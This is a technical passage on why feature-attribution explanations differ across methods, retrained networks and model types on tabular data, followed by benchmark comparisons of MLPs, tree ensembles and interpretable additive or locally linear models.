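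Most users don't have a planted answer or the time to build one, so they use general quality scores. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 real datasets to apply five of these scores to LIME, Kernel SHAP and an ablation method that replaces one column at a time. Two of the scores measure faithfulness by perturbing columns and checking whether those with large attributions affect the prediction most. Two measure how much the explanation changes when the row changes slightly. The last measures complexity as the entropy of the columns' shares of the total attribution, which is low when a few columns have most of it.

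They found that better predictions don't always come with better explanations, and that the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its columns seemed to matter more. They chose methods that also work on neural networks but didn't test any networks, so their findings don't show how the scores behave on an MLP.

A wrong explanation can get good scores. An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable, and one that puts all the attribution on a single column has the lowest possible complexity, even if the model doesn't use that column. For the borrower at (5, 2), the attributions of 1.5 and 1.5 get the worst possible complexity score for two columns, $\ln 2$, although the columns matter equally. They score better on faithfulness, because resetting either column to its baseline lowers the output by the same amount. But that is also true of the linear model, so even a perfect faithfulness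 score wouldn't show which of the two models the lender is using.

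## Comparing explanations across models trained on the same table

Suppose an MLP and a logistic regression both reject a loan applicant, and the lender explains each decision with Shapley values. The two lists of reasons might differ. They would match if the models computed the same function, because exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline depend only on a model's outputs, but models trained on real tables rarely agree that closely. Explanations can also differ because the analyst changed the explanation method, retrained a network from another random start, or picked one of several equally accurate models. A comparison of MLPs with classical models has to account for all these causes.

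### Different methods on one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared different explanation methods on the same model. They used two tables, COMPAS and German Credit. COMPAS has seven columns on 4,937 criminal defendants, and the outcome is whether a commercial risk score rated them high or low. German Credit has twenty columns on 1,000 loan applicants. For an MLP trained on COMPAS, they compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. In ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, meaning the two methods tended to rank the columns in opposite orders for those defendants.

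Explanation methods disagreed about as much for the MLP as for a logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly, so methods go wrong in different ways. But some of the disagreement is unrelated to complexity. In the logistic regression on the raw loan columns, spare income has a gradient of −1.5, because more income lowers the risk, but a Shapley value of +1.5 for a borrower in group D, whose spare income is below average. Both numbers are correct, and the model has no hidden units. The results on COMPAS fit this account. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient times input, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other.

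Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered disagreements between explanation methods. In 86 percent of responses to a separate study, participants either resolved such disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to resolve them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree. This would make analysts' work easier, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is good. For the shortfall model, Shapley values and integrated gradients both gave attributions of 1.5 and 1.5, and neither revealed the ReLU.

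### Retraining the same network

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, changed details of training that shouldn't affect the task, such as the random seed or the order of the training examples. They then took the attributions from two trained copies, $a$ and $b$, and trained a logistic regression to guess which copy each attribution came from. If its accuracy is $M_{ab}$, the consistency of the explanations is

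$$C = 1 - \text{average of } 2\,|M_{ab} - 0.5|$$

over all the pairs they compared. A score of 1 means that the classifier can only guess, and 0 means that it can always tell the copies apart.

On images of handwritten digits, MLPs scored 0.07 with SHAP, which means the classifier picked the right network about 97 percent of the time. Support vector machines scored 0.94, which means it picked the right model about 53 percent of the time. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, like training a logistic regression, so changing the seed has little effect on the trained model.

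The 0.07 may be less bad than it sounds, because a classifier can recognize a network from a small, regular difference in a few pixels even if both networks rank the pixels almost identically. The test also used images rather than tabular data, and a deeper network on chest X-rays scored 0.33.

For something closer to a table, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, generated 1,000 rows with four columns and the target

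$$-8\cos(x_1 - x_2)\cos(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5x_3$$

plus a little noise. They trained five MLPs, all of which fitted well, with errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on a target whose standard deviation was 4.91. They then explained a row with the same value in every column. By symmetry, $x_1$ and $x_2$ should matter equally there. Four of the networks ranked $x_2$ higher and one ranked $x_1$ higher, and the dissenter had the second-lowest error. The five also disagreed about the sign of $x_4$, which has no effect on the target. They did agree that $x_1$ and $x_2$ mattered more than $x_3$.

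The target equals $-4\cos 2x_1 - 4\cos 2x_2 + 1.5x_3$, so a generalized additive model could fit it with three curves, even though the target looks like an interaction. Explanations of retrained MLPs can therefore differ even when there is no interaction to learn.

### Many good models of one table

Those five networks are a small sample from what statisticians call the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error stays below a chosen limit:

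$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \text{error of } h \le \epsilon\}$$

Laberge and colleagues worked out how far attributions can vary within this set. For additive regression the calculation is exact, because the acceptable coefficients form an ellipsoid around the best ones. For random forests, they trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest that could be built from at least $m$ of them.

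They tried kernel regression, a smooth non-linear model, on COMPAS scores, comparing a young Black defendant who had a high score with an older white defendant who had a low one. In the best-fitting model, race helped to explain the gap. When they allowed the loss to rise by 2 percent, some models gave race a negative attribution, while age always remained the most important column. An analyst who trained only one model could have reported either sign for race. (The models imitate the commercial score from seven columns, so they can't settle what the score itself depends on.)

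On the Adult census data, an error limit of 17 percent, about three percentage points above the lowest error, allowed any forest with at least 798 of the same 1,000 trees. For one woman with a low predicted income, none of these forests gave gender much weight. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could argue in court that there was no chance that any of its models relied on gender for this prediction. That goes too far, because any two of the forests share at least 596 trees, which makes them much less varied than their number implies, and the set contains no other type of model.

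### Trees, linear models and MLPs

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tests whether the type of model affects explanations when predictions agree. The preprint covers 24 datasets, with four tree ensembles and a logistic regression trained three times on each. It keeps only the test rows where all five models predict the same label, about 68 percent on average. For each row, it compares every pair of models by the rank correlation of their SHAP values, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

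The mean correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. The gap was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. Across all pairs, 35.4 percent of the correlations were below 0.5, the preprint's cut-off for substantial disagreement.

A smaller test added MLPs:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
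| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| MLP and MLP | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| MLP and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| MLP and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

An MLP and a classical model that reach the same decision therefore often have different explanations. But replacing an MLP with another MLP changes the ranking almost as much as replacing it with a tree ensemble, so for MLPs, little of the disagreement comes from the type of model. Thackshanaramana calls this result "genuinely complicated" and attributes it to the randomness of training, which fits what Laberge and colleagues saw in their five networks.

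The preprint's most striking example comes from Adult, which is not on its list of 24 datasets. XGBoost and a logistic regression made the same prediction for 200 people, but the models' top three columns differed for 99.5 percent of them. XGBoost consistently relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the regression relied on years of education, sex and age. The regression would alarm an auditor looking for sex discrimination, and XGBoost would not. The example also shows that the forests of Laberge and colleagues can rule out very little.

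Still, these columns overlap. The value "Husband" in the relationship column, for example, implies both sex and marital status. The regression's top three features are also numeric or two-valued, whereas XGBoost's are unordered categories. If the categories were encoded as arbitrary numbers, a linear model could make little use of them, and the contrast would partly reflect the encoding.

### What "the same prediction" leaves open

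The preprint calls two models equivalent if they give the same yes/no label, which is a weak condition. On the loan table, the regression on the raw columns could give group B a default risk of 0.25 percent, while the shortfall network gives 4.7 percent. A sensible lender would approve group B at either risk, so the models would count as equivalent. But they compute different functions, so their explanations differ. With a baseline of 4 for both columns, the regression's Shapley values for group B are both −1.5, and the network's are both 0.

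The models in the experiment don't meet the preprint's definition, which requires them to agree on the label of every row in the dataset. At least one of the five disagreed on about a third of the test rows, and the logistic regression was less accurate on average (79.2 percent, against 81.8 to 82.7 percent for the trees). Dropping the rows where the models disagreed doesn't remove the difference between them, because a Shapley value also depends on what a model predicts for mixtures of the row and the baseline.

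A controlled experiment was meant to isolate the effect of model type by training the models on the same rows. Explanations from two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana regards this as the central result. But by default XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree, so the seed has nothing to randomize and the two XGBoost models were probably identical.

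### Two versions of TreeSHAP

The preprint uses TreeSHAP for its tree ensembles and Kernel SHAP for its logistic regression, so the explanation method changes with the model. This matters because TreeSHAP has two versions that handle unrevealed columns differently. The interventional version fills them in from baseline rows. The path-dependent version follows both branches at a split on an unrevealed column and weights each branch by the share of training rows that went down it.

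To see the difference, suppose groups A and C each make up 40 percent of the lender's borrowers, and B and D 10 percent each. The average default risk is then 9.5 percent. One tree splits on repayment first and then on spare income, another does it the other way round, and both give 50 percent to group D and 5 percent to everyone else. For a borrower in group D, the attributions in percentage points are:

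| Tree and version | Repayment | Spare income |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment first, path-dependent | 13.5 | 27 |
| Spare income first, path-dependent | 27 | 13.5 |
| Either tree, interventional | 20.25 | 20.25 |

The path-dependent version reverses the ranking although the predictions are identical. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom et al., 2023) gives a similar pair of trees, and *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a pair in which a column's attribution changes sign. Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional version as the default. If the preprint used the path-dependent version, part of the gap it reports could come from the shape of the trees.

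One check in the preprint avoids this problem by using LIME for every model on five datasets. The mean correlations were 0.658 between trees and 0.580 between trees and the regression, so the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana argues that LIME makes all models look more alike because it fits a linear model to each of them. The switch to a single method could also have reduced the gap, and the results can't separate the two effects.

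### The theorem

Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem that the gap between the Shapley values of trees and linear models never disappears, however large the dataset, if the true relationship contains an interaction. The argument is that two tree models that give the same labels both approach the true function as the data grow, so their Shapley values converge. A linear model cannot represent the interaction, so its Shapley values stay different from a tree's.

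The formal proof of the first step assumes only that the models' labels agree, not that the models are trees. It would therefore also apply to a tree and a linear model with the same labels, so their Shapley values would have to converge, which contradicts the second step. The contradiction is resolved if the first step explains labels and the second explains scores. But then the two steps can't be combined, because models can agree on every label and still have different scores.

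The theorem's exception, that the gap is zero if the true relationship has no interactions, is also wrong. Suppose the risk of death depends only on body temperature and rises on both sides of 37°C, and the table also contains some irrelevant columns. A tree can follow this curve and will give temperature a large attribution for a patient with a fever, while a linear model may give it almost none.

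The theorem also does not explain the results for MLPs. It applies to types of model that can approximate different sets of functions, but sufficiently large trees and MLPs can approximate the same ones. The theorem therefore predicts no lasting gap between them, so the measured correlation of 0.51 must have some other cause.

The measurements don't depend on the proof. They are decent evidence that models with the same labels often rank columns differently, but much weaker evidence that the type of model causes the difference.

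### An MLP that sided with the linear models

González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, used the same SHAP procedure for all twelve types of model. The table had 199 mutated protein fragments from tumours, and the models predicted which ones would provoke an immune response. Two columns listed the gene each fragment came from and the HLA allele, the variant of the molecule that displays the fragment on the cell's surface.

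In the MLP, the gene received 72 percent of the total attribution and the HLA allele 13 percent. The attributions in the linear models were similar. In the tree models, the gene received at most 4 percent and the allele between 37 and 60 percent. The MLP and XGBoost were about equally accurate, with balanced accuracies of 0.709 and 0.718.

González then retrained the models without the disputed columns. Removing the gene raised the MLP's balanced accuracy slightly, to 0.724. Removing the allele as well lowered it to 0.521, close to guessing. To find out why a dispensable column had such a large attribution, González shuffled the genes at random among the fragments and trained the models again. The shuffled column received almost the same share of the MLP's attribution as the real one.

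One-hot encoding caused this by turning each of the table's 173 different genes into its own yes/no column. Most genes occurred only once, so the MLP could use a gene's weight to memorize a single fragment. SHAP's explanation of the fitted model may well have been accurate, although González describes this as a failure of SHAP. The model did rely on the gene for the fragments it had memorized, but that doesn't help with new ones.

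The shuffling test can also be wrong about which columns matter. In the group of models that includes the MLP, the allele's real share was on average only 1.03 times its shuffled share, so the test would dismiss the allele as well. Yet the MLP lost more accuracy without the allele than any other model did. An analyst should retrain without a column before deciding that it doesn't matter.

### Agreement scores

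Thackshanaramana proposes checking each explanation against other models. For $k$ models that give a row the same label, the reliability score is the average rank correlation over all pairs of their attributions:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \rho(\phi_i, \phi_j)$$

The lender may report the explanation if the score is above 0.7, and should warn that the reasons are uncertain if it is below 0.5. When the score was computed from four models and tested on a fifth, the fifth model agreed 89.2 percent of the time for high-scoring rows and 34.1 percent for low-scoring ones. The cut-offs were chosen using the same datasets, so they may work less well on others.

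The score depends on which models the lender includes. With four tree ensembles and a logistic regression, six of the ten pairs contain only tree ensembles. If those six pairs have a correlation of 0.95 and the four pairs with the regression have 0.4, the score is 0.73. A lender that uses the regression would then report the regression's explanation as reliable, although it disagrees with the explanations from all four tree ensembles.

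Rank correlation can also hide the difference that matters most to the person concerned. In the preprint's worked example, XGBoost ranks a defendant's prior convictions first and age second, and the logistic regression reverses them. The preprint gives the correlation as 0.30, but recalculating it from the six columns listed, with any column missing from a model's list placed last, gives about 0.66. By the preprint's cut-off, the two explanations don't substantially disagree, even though they give different main reasons.

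### Keeping only the shared rankings

Laberge and colleagues report only what all the good models agree on. They leave out a column if the models disagree about the sign of its attribution, and they rank one column as more important than another only if every model does. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. For the five MLPs, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rank above $x_3$ but aren't ranked against each other, and $x_4$ is left out.

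Requiring every model to agree leaves many questions unanswered. On Adult, the partial orders kept 54 percent of the statements that a single model would have yielded. If even one model out of a thousand contradicts a statement, the partial order omits it. A majority vote would keep more statements, but they can form a cycle. If three models rank the columns $a > b > c$, $b > c > a$ and $c > a > b$, then two out of three put $a$ above $b$, two put $b$ above $c$, and two put $c$ above $a$. The analyst also has to choose the error limit, and a looser limit leaves fewer statements.

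The method covers additive regression, kernel regression and random forests, but not MLPs, because nobody can search all the networks that fit a table well. Laberge and colleagues suggest training a few networks that are as different as possible. That could reveal a fragile explanation, but even if the explanations matched, there would be no guarantee that another network would give the same one.

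## Accuracy on real tables, with and without readable features

A lender who worries about unstable explanations could choose a model that people can read, if it predicts well enough. The accuracy the lender would give up depends on how much an MLP's learned features add on real tables. A few years ago they seemed to add nothing, because tree ensembles, which have no hidden units, beat MLPs on most tables.

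### Why trees used to win

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree ensembles with MLPs and more elaborate neural networks in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* On their main benchmark of 45 datasets, with training sets of at most 10,000 rows, the tree ensembles predicted better, even after long tuning. To find out why, the researchers altered the tables and checked which models became less accurate.

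One experiment rotated the data, replacing the columns with mixtures of columns. Rotating the loan table by 45 degrees, for example, would replace repayment and spare income with $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$. Rotation loses no information, since it can be reversed. But the trees' accuracy fell sharply, while the accuracy of a ResNet (an MLP with shortcut connections around its layers) hardly changed, so the ResNet beat the trees on rotated tables.

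The network's indifference follows from the way its first layer works. If a rotation $Q$ turns each row $x$ into $Qx$, a network can compensate by rotating its first-layer weights $W$ as well:

$$(WQ^\top)(Qx) = Wx$$

Plain gradient descent makes this adjustment by itself, because each update to the first layer is an error multiplied by the inputs, so it rotates with them. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution, they favour no direction either, and the network treats a named column like any other direction in the input space. This also helps explain why hidden units are hard to name, since nothing in the procedure favours a unit that depends on one column over one that depends on a combination of twenty.

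Mixing columns freely helps on some tables. The rotated loan table has a column proportional to $x_1 - x_2$, so a tree could separate group D with a single cut. But the results suggest that the patterns in most real tables tend to follow the original columns. For example, risk might jump at a certain age.

In another experiment, Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the least important columns, which narrowed the gap between the MLP-like networks and the trees. Adding columns of random noise widened it. A tree can ignore a useless column by never splitting on it, but an MLP has to learn a small weight for it in every first-layer unit. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that the number of training rows a rotation-invariant method needs can grow at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

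They also smoothed the training outcomes, replacing each one with a weighted average over nearby rows:

$$\tilde y_i = \frac{\sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, y_j}{\sum_j K(x_i, x_j)}$$

The weight $K$ is larger for rows that are closer together. Even light smoothing noticeably lowered the trees' accuracy on the unsmoothed test data, but it barely affected the networks. The networks had apparently not been fitting the sharp changes in the outcome, so they lost little accuracy when smoothing removed those changes.

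Later MLPs correct for some of this. RealMLP, introduced by Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart in 2024, multiplies each column by a trainable scale before combining the columns. The network can then reduce a useless column's influence by shrinking its scale, instead of adjusting a weight in every unit. RealMLP also expands each numerical column into several values, which makes sharp changes easier to fit. TabM trains many MLPs that share most of their weights and averages their predictions.

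### MLPs on the leaderboards

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena* to replace the benchmarks used in older comparisons. They reviewed 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51, discarding duplicates, artificial data, images converted to tables, and tables that had data leaks or were unsuitable for random splits. Only 12 of the 47 datasets they examined from Grinsztajn and colleagues' collection met their criteria. They tested each model with its default settings, with the best of about 200 combinations of settings, and as a weighted average of versions with different settings.

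TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. If models A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the expected share of tables on which A beats B is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

A 400-point lead means winning about 91 percent of the time. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

In a 2025 study, CatBoost, an ensemble of boosted trees, came first when models were only tuned. Averaging predictions across settings helped the neural networks more than the trees, and brought RealMLP and TabM level with or slightly ahead of LightGBM, another boosted-tree ensemble. The differences among the top models were not statistically significant, so the study supports a tie between good MLPs and boosted trees more than a win for either.

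TabArena updates its leaderboard as new models arrive. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reprint it as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries:

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1,220 | 1,406 | 1,476 |
| TabM | 1,284 | 1,372 | 1,422 |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,368 | 1,411 |
| CatBoost | 1,361 | 1,389 | 1,400 |
| Ordinary MLP | about 1,070 | 1,202 | 1,271 |
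| Explainable boosting machine | 1,192 | 1,220 | 1,254 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 861 | 949 | 988 |

Tabular foundation models hold the first nineteen places. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, has a rating of 1,957 with its default settings, which implies that it beats the best version of RealMLP on about 94 percent of tables. RealMLP, in 21st place, is the highest-ranked MLP and should beat LightGBM on about 59 percent of tables.

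The explainable boosting machine is the most relevant comparison for readability because it is an additive model. The best RealMLP should beat it on 78 percent of tables, but an ordinary MLP should do so on only 52 percent, so learning hidden features is not enough to beat a readable model by much. Most of RealMLP's lead comes from tuning and averaging, since it is only 28 points ahead with default settings. Averaging several networks makes the result harder to read because it multiplies the hidden units, whereas the average of several additive models that predict an amount is still an additive model.

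Elo ratings are comparable only within one list. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports a ranking of 37 methods on the same 51 datasets, in which the best RealMLP has a rating of 1,558 instead of 1,476. The choice of tables also matters. xRFM came first on TALENT's regression tables but has a rating of only 1,336 in this ranking.

TabArena also leaves out tables where the test rows come from a later period or from different groups of people, although lenders face that situation. Cheng, Gao and colleagues give results for BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets that includes such tables. The tuned and averaged RealMLP again rates above CatBoost, by 1,206 to 1,169 on classification and 1,274 to 1,182 on regression. The ranking includes no additive model.

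### Biomedical tables

Biomedical data often has far more columns than TabArena's tables, and sometimes few rows. Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, compared 21 models on 94 such datasets, ranging from health records to gene activity. (They tested two more models on the classification tasks only.) A model's mean rank would be 1 if it won on every dataset:

| Model | Mean rank | Mean score, from 0 (worst model) to 1 (best) |
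|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 8.0 | 0.836 |
| TabM | 8.2 | 0.861 |
| RealMLP | 8.5 | 0.841 |
| CatBoost | 9.1 | 0.823 |
| LightGBM | 10.0 | 0.761 |
| Ordinary MLP | 10.6 | 0.803 |
| Elastic net (penalized linear model) | 10.9 | 0.765 |
| Linear model without a penalty | 15.2 | 0.538 |
| Single decision tree | 18.8 | 0.279 |

At least one foundation model was among the top five on 88 datasets, compared with 57 for trees, 48 for networks trained on the table itself and 41 for classical baselines such as linear models. But the pairwise tests showed no significant differences among the ten models with the best mean ranks, which include TabM, RealMLP, CatBoost and LightGBM. TabICLv2 took a median of 24 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, compared with 0.4 seconds for TabM and 0.05 for CatBoost.

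The elastic net is a regression on the original columns, with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It came close to the ordinary MLP by mean rank, which suggests that with many columns and limited data, controlling the weights can matter about as much as learning new features. The single decision tree came last, so a readable model may still be a poor choice. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues didn't test an additive model, so we can't tell from their results how much of the remaining gap such a model would close.

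### Additive networks

A neural additive model, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, has the same form as any generalized additive model, but each curve comes from its own small MLP:

$$z = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j), \qquad f_j(x_j) = c_j + \sum_k v_{jk}\max(0,\; w_{jk}x_j + b_{jk})$$

(This version has one hidden layer and ReLUs. The real ones may have more layers and other non-linearities.) The hidden units are no easier to name than before, but nobody needs to name them, because each small network has a single input and a plot of its output over the range of that column shows everything it can do. However, no hidden unit combines columns, so the model can't represent an interaction such as the one in the loan table. In Agarwal and colleagues' own tests, the models came close to an ordinary MLP and to XGBoost on data such as COMPAS, but were clearly worse on California house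 prices, where latitude and longitude matter jointly.

Adding terms for selected pairs of columns removes much of this limit:

$$z = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j) \in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

In the explainable boosting machine, small trees build the curves and the two-column terms, and an automatic search chooses the set of pairs $P$. A person can view each pair's term as a coloured map. The form fits the loan table exactly, but in more than one way, because one could subtract any curve $g(x_1)$ from the pair's map and add it to the repayment curve without changing any prediction. To settle on one version, analysts usually require each map to average to zero along both of its columns.

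With that rule and the four equal groups, the log-odds of default split as follows:

| Group | Baseline | Repayment | Spare income | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.75 | −3 |
| B | −2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 | +0.75 | −3 |
| C | −2.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −3 |
| D | −2.25 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |

The split is exact, but it is harder to read than the analyst's shortfall column. Group B's pair term is positive, which looks like a reason for concern, although those borrowers have plenty of money. A reader has to combine three terms to see what the shortfall column shows directly. A model with 20 columns can also have up to 190 pairs, and it can't represent an interaction of three columns unless someone writes a column that combines some of them.

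### Where the pairs are enough

Elo counts how often one model beats another and ignores the margin. The scores for individual tables that Erickson and colleagues published in 2025 show how much an additive model with pairs gives up. All the models here are tuned and averaged:

| Table and measure | Linear or logistic | Explainable boosting machine | Ordinary MLP | RealMLP | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
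| Home equity credit (AUC) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| Credit card default (AUC) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.785 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.827 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Accepting a coupon (AUC) | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.845 |
| Health insurance costs (error) | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,534 | 4,535 | 4,512 |
| Maternal health risk (log loss) | 0.784 | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.436 | 0.461 |
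| Protein structure (error) | 5.142 | 4.226 | 3.228 | 3.125 | 3.384 |

Higher is better for AUC and lower is better for the rest. Log loss penalizes confident predictions that turn out to be wrong.

On both credit tables, the additive model scores within 0.002 of RealMLP, a smaller difference than the variation between test splits. Much of the gain over logistic regression comes from fitting curves, because the relationship between a single column and risk is often nonlinear. On the protein table, RealMLP's error is 26 percent lower than the additive model's, and even the ordinary MLP does much better than the additive model. Several chemical measurements there probably interact in ways that the additive model's pairwise terms can't represent.

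Maternal health risk is an exception to the apparent pattern that additive models suffice for medicine and lending but fail in the natural sciences. The additive model and the ordinary MLP do equally badly on it compared with RealMLP and LightGBM. An analyst would have found that out only by training several types of model.

The type of target also matters. Based on the October 2026 ratings, RealMLP should beat the explainable boosting machine on 72 percent of the classification tables and 95 percent of the regression tables, though the regression figure is less certain because there are only 13 such tables. In classification, an ordinary MLP (rated 1,298) has no advantage over the explainable boosting machine (1,302).

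### A linear model for every row

Other designs keep the interactions and give every row its own linear formula. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, train an MLP that outputs the coefficients of a linear model instead of a prediction. For a target that is an amount, the prediction is

$$f(x) = w_0(x) + \sum_m w_m(x)\, x_m$$

where the MLP computes every $w_m(x)$ from the whole row. For classification, each class has its own set of coefficients. Training minimizes the usual prediction error plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_m |w_m(x)|$, which pushes unneeded coefficients towards zero. The attribution for a column is the product $w_m(x)\,x_m$.

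Kadra and colleagues tested these networks on 35 classification datasets. They report that the networks are as accurate as black-box deep networks, perform comparably to strong tabular classifiers such as CatBoost and random forests, and do better than earlier networks with built-in explanations. The networks' attributions were also competitive with those of SHAP and LIME on synthetic tables with known structure.

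It is unsurprising that the linear form costs so little accuracy, because it barely restricts the model. If the coefficients may depend on the row in any way, a network can set them all to zero and put any function whatever into $w_0(x)$. Many different coefficients can therefore give the same prediction. Suppose the target is $x_1 x_2$ and the row is $(3, 4)$, so the correct output is 12. Each of these formulas gives it:

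| $w_0$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is smallest for the second line, which gives all the credit to $x_2$ only because 4 is larger than 3. The third line seems fairest, because the columns play the same role in the product. A trained network has to produce coefficients for many rows at once, so it may not give all the credit to one column, but nothing in the loss function favours the fair answer.

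The coefficients also don't show what would happen if a column changed, because the change would alter the coefficients too. The true slope is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_m} = w_m(x) + \frac{\partial w_0}{\partial x_m} + \sum_k x_k \frac{\partial w_k}{\partial x_m}$$

The second formula in the table gives $w_1 = 0$, but raising $x_1$ from 3 to 4 raises the output from 12 to 16. Unwrapping an ordinary ReLU network does give the exact slopes.

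Kadra and colleagues argue that the formulas nevertheless apply to nearby rows. In a test with two classes shaped like interlocking crescents, a row's formula correctly classified 84 percent of the ten nearest rows from each class and 77 percent of the nearest 200. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and the full network classified every row correctly. So the formulas do apply to nearby rows, but less accurately than the full network.

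A rejected applicant can thus read the coefficients but not the reasons for them. If the lender's network gives spare income a large weight for one person and almost none for another, the reason is inside the MLP. REALM assigns rows to groups with a readable logistic regression, which does explain such differences but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### Borrowing similarity from a foundation model

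Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, obtain each row's coefficients from a regression on similar rows. Their method, TICL³, uses the foundation model TabICLv2:

1. TabICLv2 produces a hidden representation and class probabilities for every training row, without seeing that row's own label.
2. An elastic net learns to predict those probabilities from the columns. It gives one set of coefficients, $P$, for the whole table.
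3. For a new row, the method finds the $k$ training rows with the most similar hidden representations.
4. A second elastic net fits what the first one missed on those $k$ rows, giving a correction $D(x)$.

In the fourth step, more similar rows count for more. If $s_i$ is the similarity of training row $i$ to the new row, its weight is

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the closest rows. The score for each class is then

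$$z(x) = b(x) + \sum_j \big(P_j + D_j(x)\big)\,x_j$$

The method limits the scores to the range from 0 to 1 and rescales them to add up to 1.

Across 386 classification tests from several benchmarks, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2 and beat CatBoost in 266 (69 percent). The unconstrained TabICLv2, which *TabICLv2* describes as state of the art when it appeared, is rated 85 Elo points above the best RealMLP on the October leaderboard. TICL³ may therefore be competitive with a good MLP, though the comparison is indirect. TICL³ also identified the relevant columns better than MAPLE, an older method that uses trees to decide which rows are similar.

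The coefficients are now partly justified, because an analyst can list the past borrowers who determined the correction, look at their weights and refit the regression. The form is also less arbitrary than freely chosen coefficients, because one formula has to fit many neighbours. Eisenberg and colleagues prove that the formula's error against TabICLv2 is small if the neighbours' representations are close to the new row's and what the shared model misses changes little between them. The bound loosens if the new row's columns are far from the neighbours' average.

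The reason TabICLv2 treats those borrowers as similar remains hidden. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't show how the columns affect the choice of neighbours or the fitted coefficients. The shared coefficients also depend on the foundation model, because they are fitted to its probabilities instead of the recorded outcomes.

The way they present the contributions can also hide part of the answer. Each column's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from the column's average, and the rest goes into a baseline that differs from row to row. For example, if the average repayment is 4 and the average spare income is 6, the shortfall network's two formulas have different baselines. For a borrower in group D, the baseline is $-3 + 1.5 \times 4 - 1.5 \times 6 = -6$, and the columns contribute 1.5 and 4.5. For a borrower without a shortfall, the baseline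 is −3 and both contributions are 0. Someone who compared only the contributions would miss the difference of 3 between the baselines.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that institutions should avoid all these compromises when the stakes are high. She denied that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. When the data are structured and the columns are meaningful, she wrote, complex and simple models often perform about equally well after proper data preparation. A readable model also helps with that preparation, because people can see its mistakes and correct the columns.

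Rudin also argues that if many different models fit a table about equally well (a large Rashomon set), at least one of them is probably readable. The variety that makes explanations of MLPs unstable is therefore also a reason to expect a good alternative. However, the set may not be large for a given table, and Rudin acknowledges that finding an accurate and simple model can be computationally hard.

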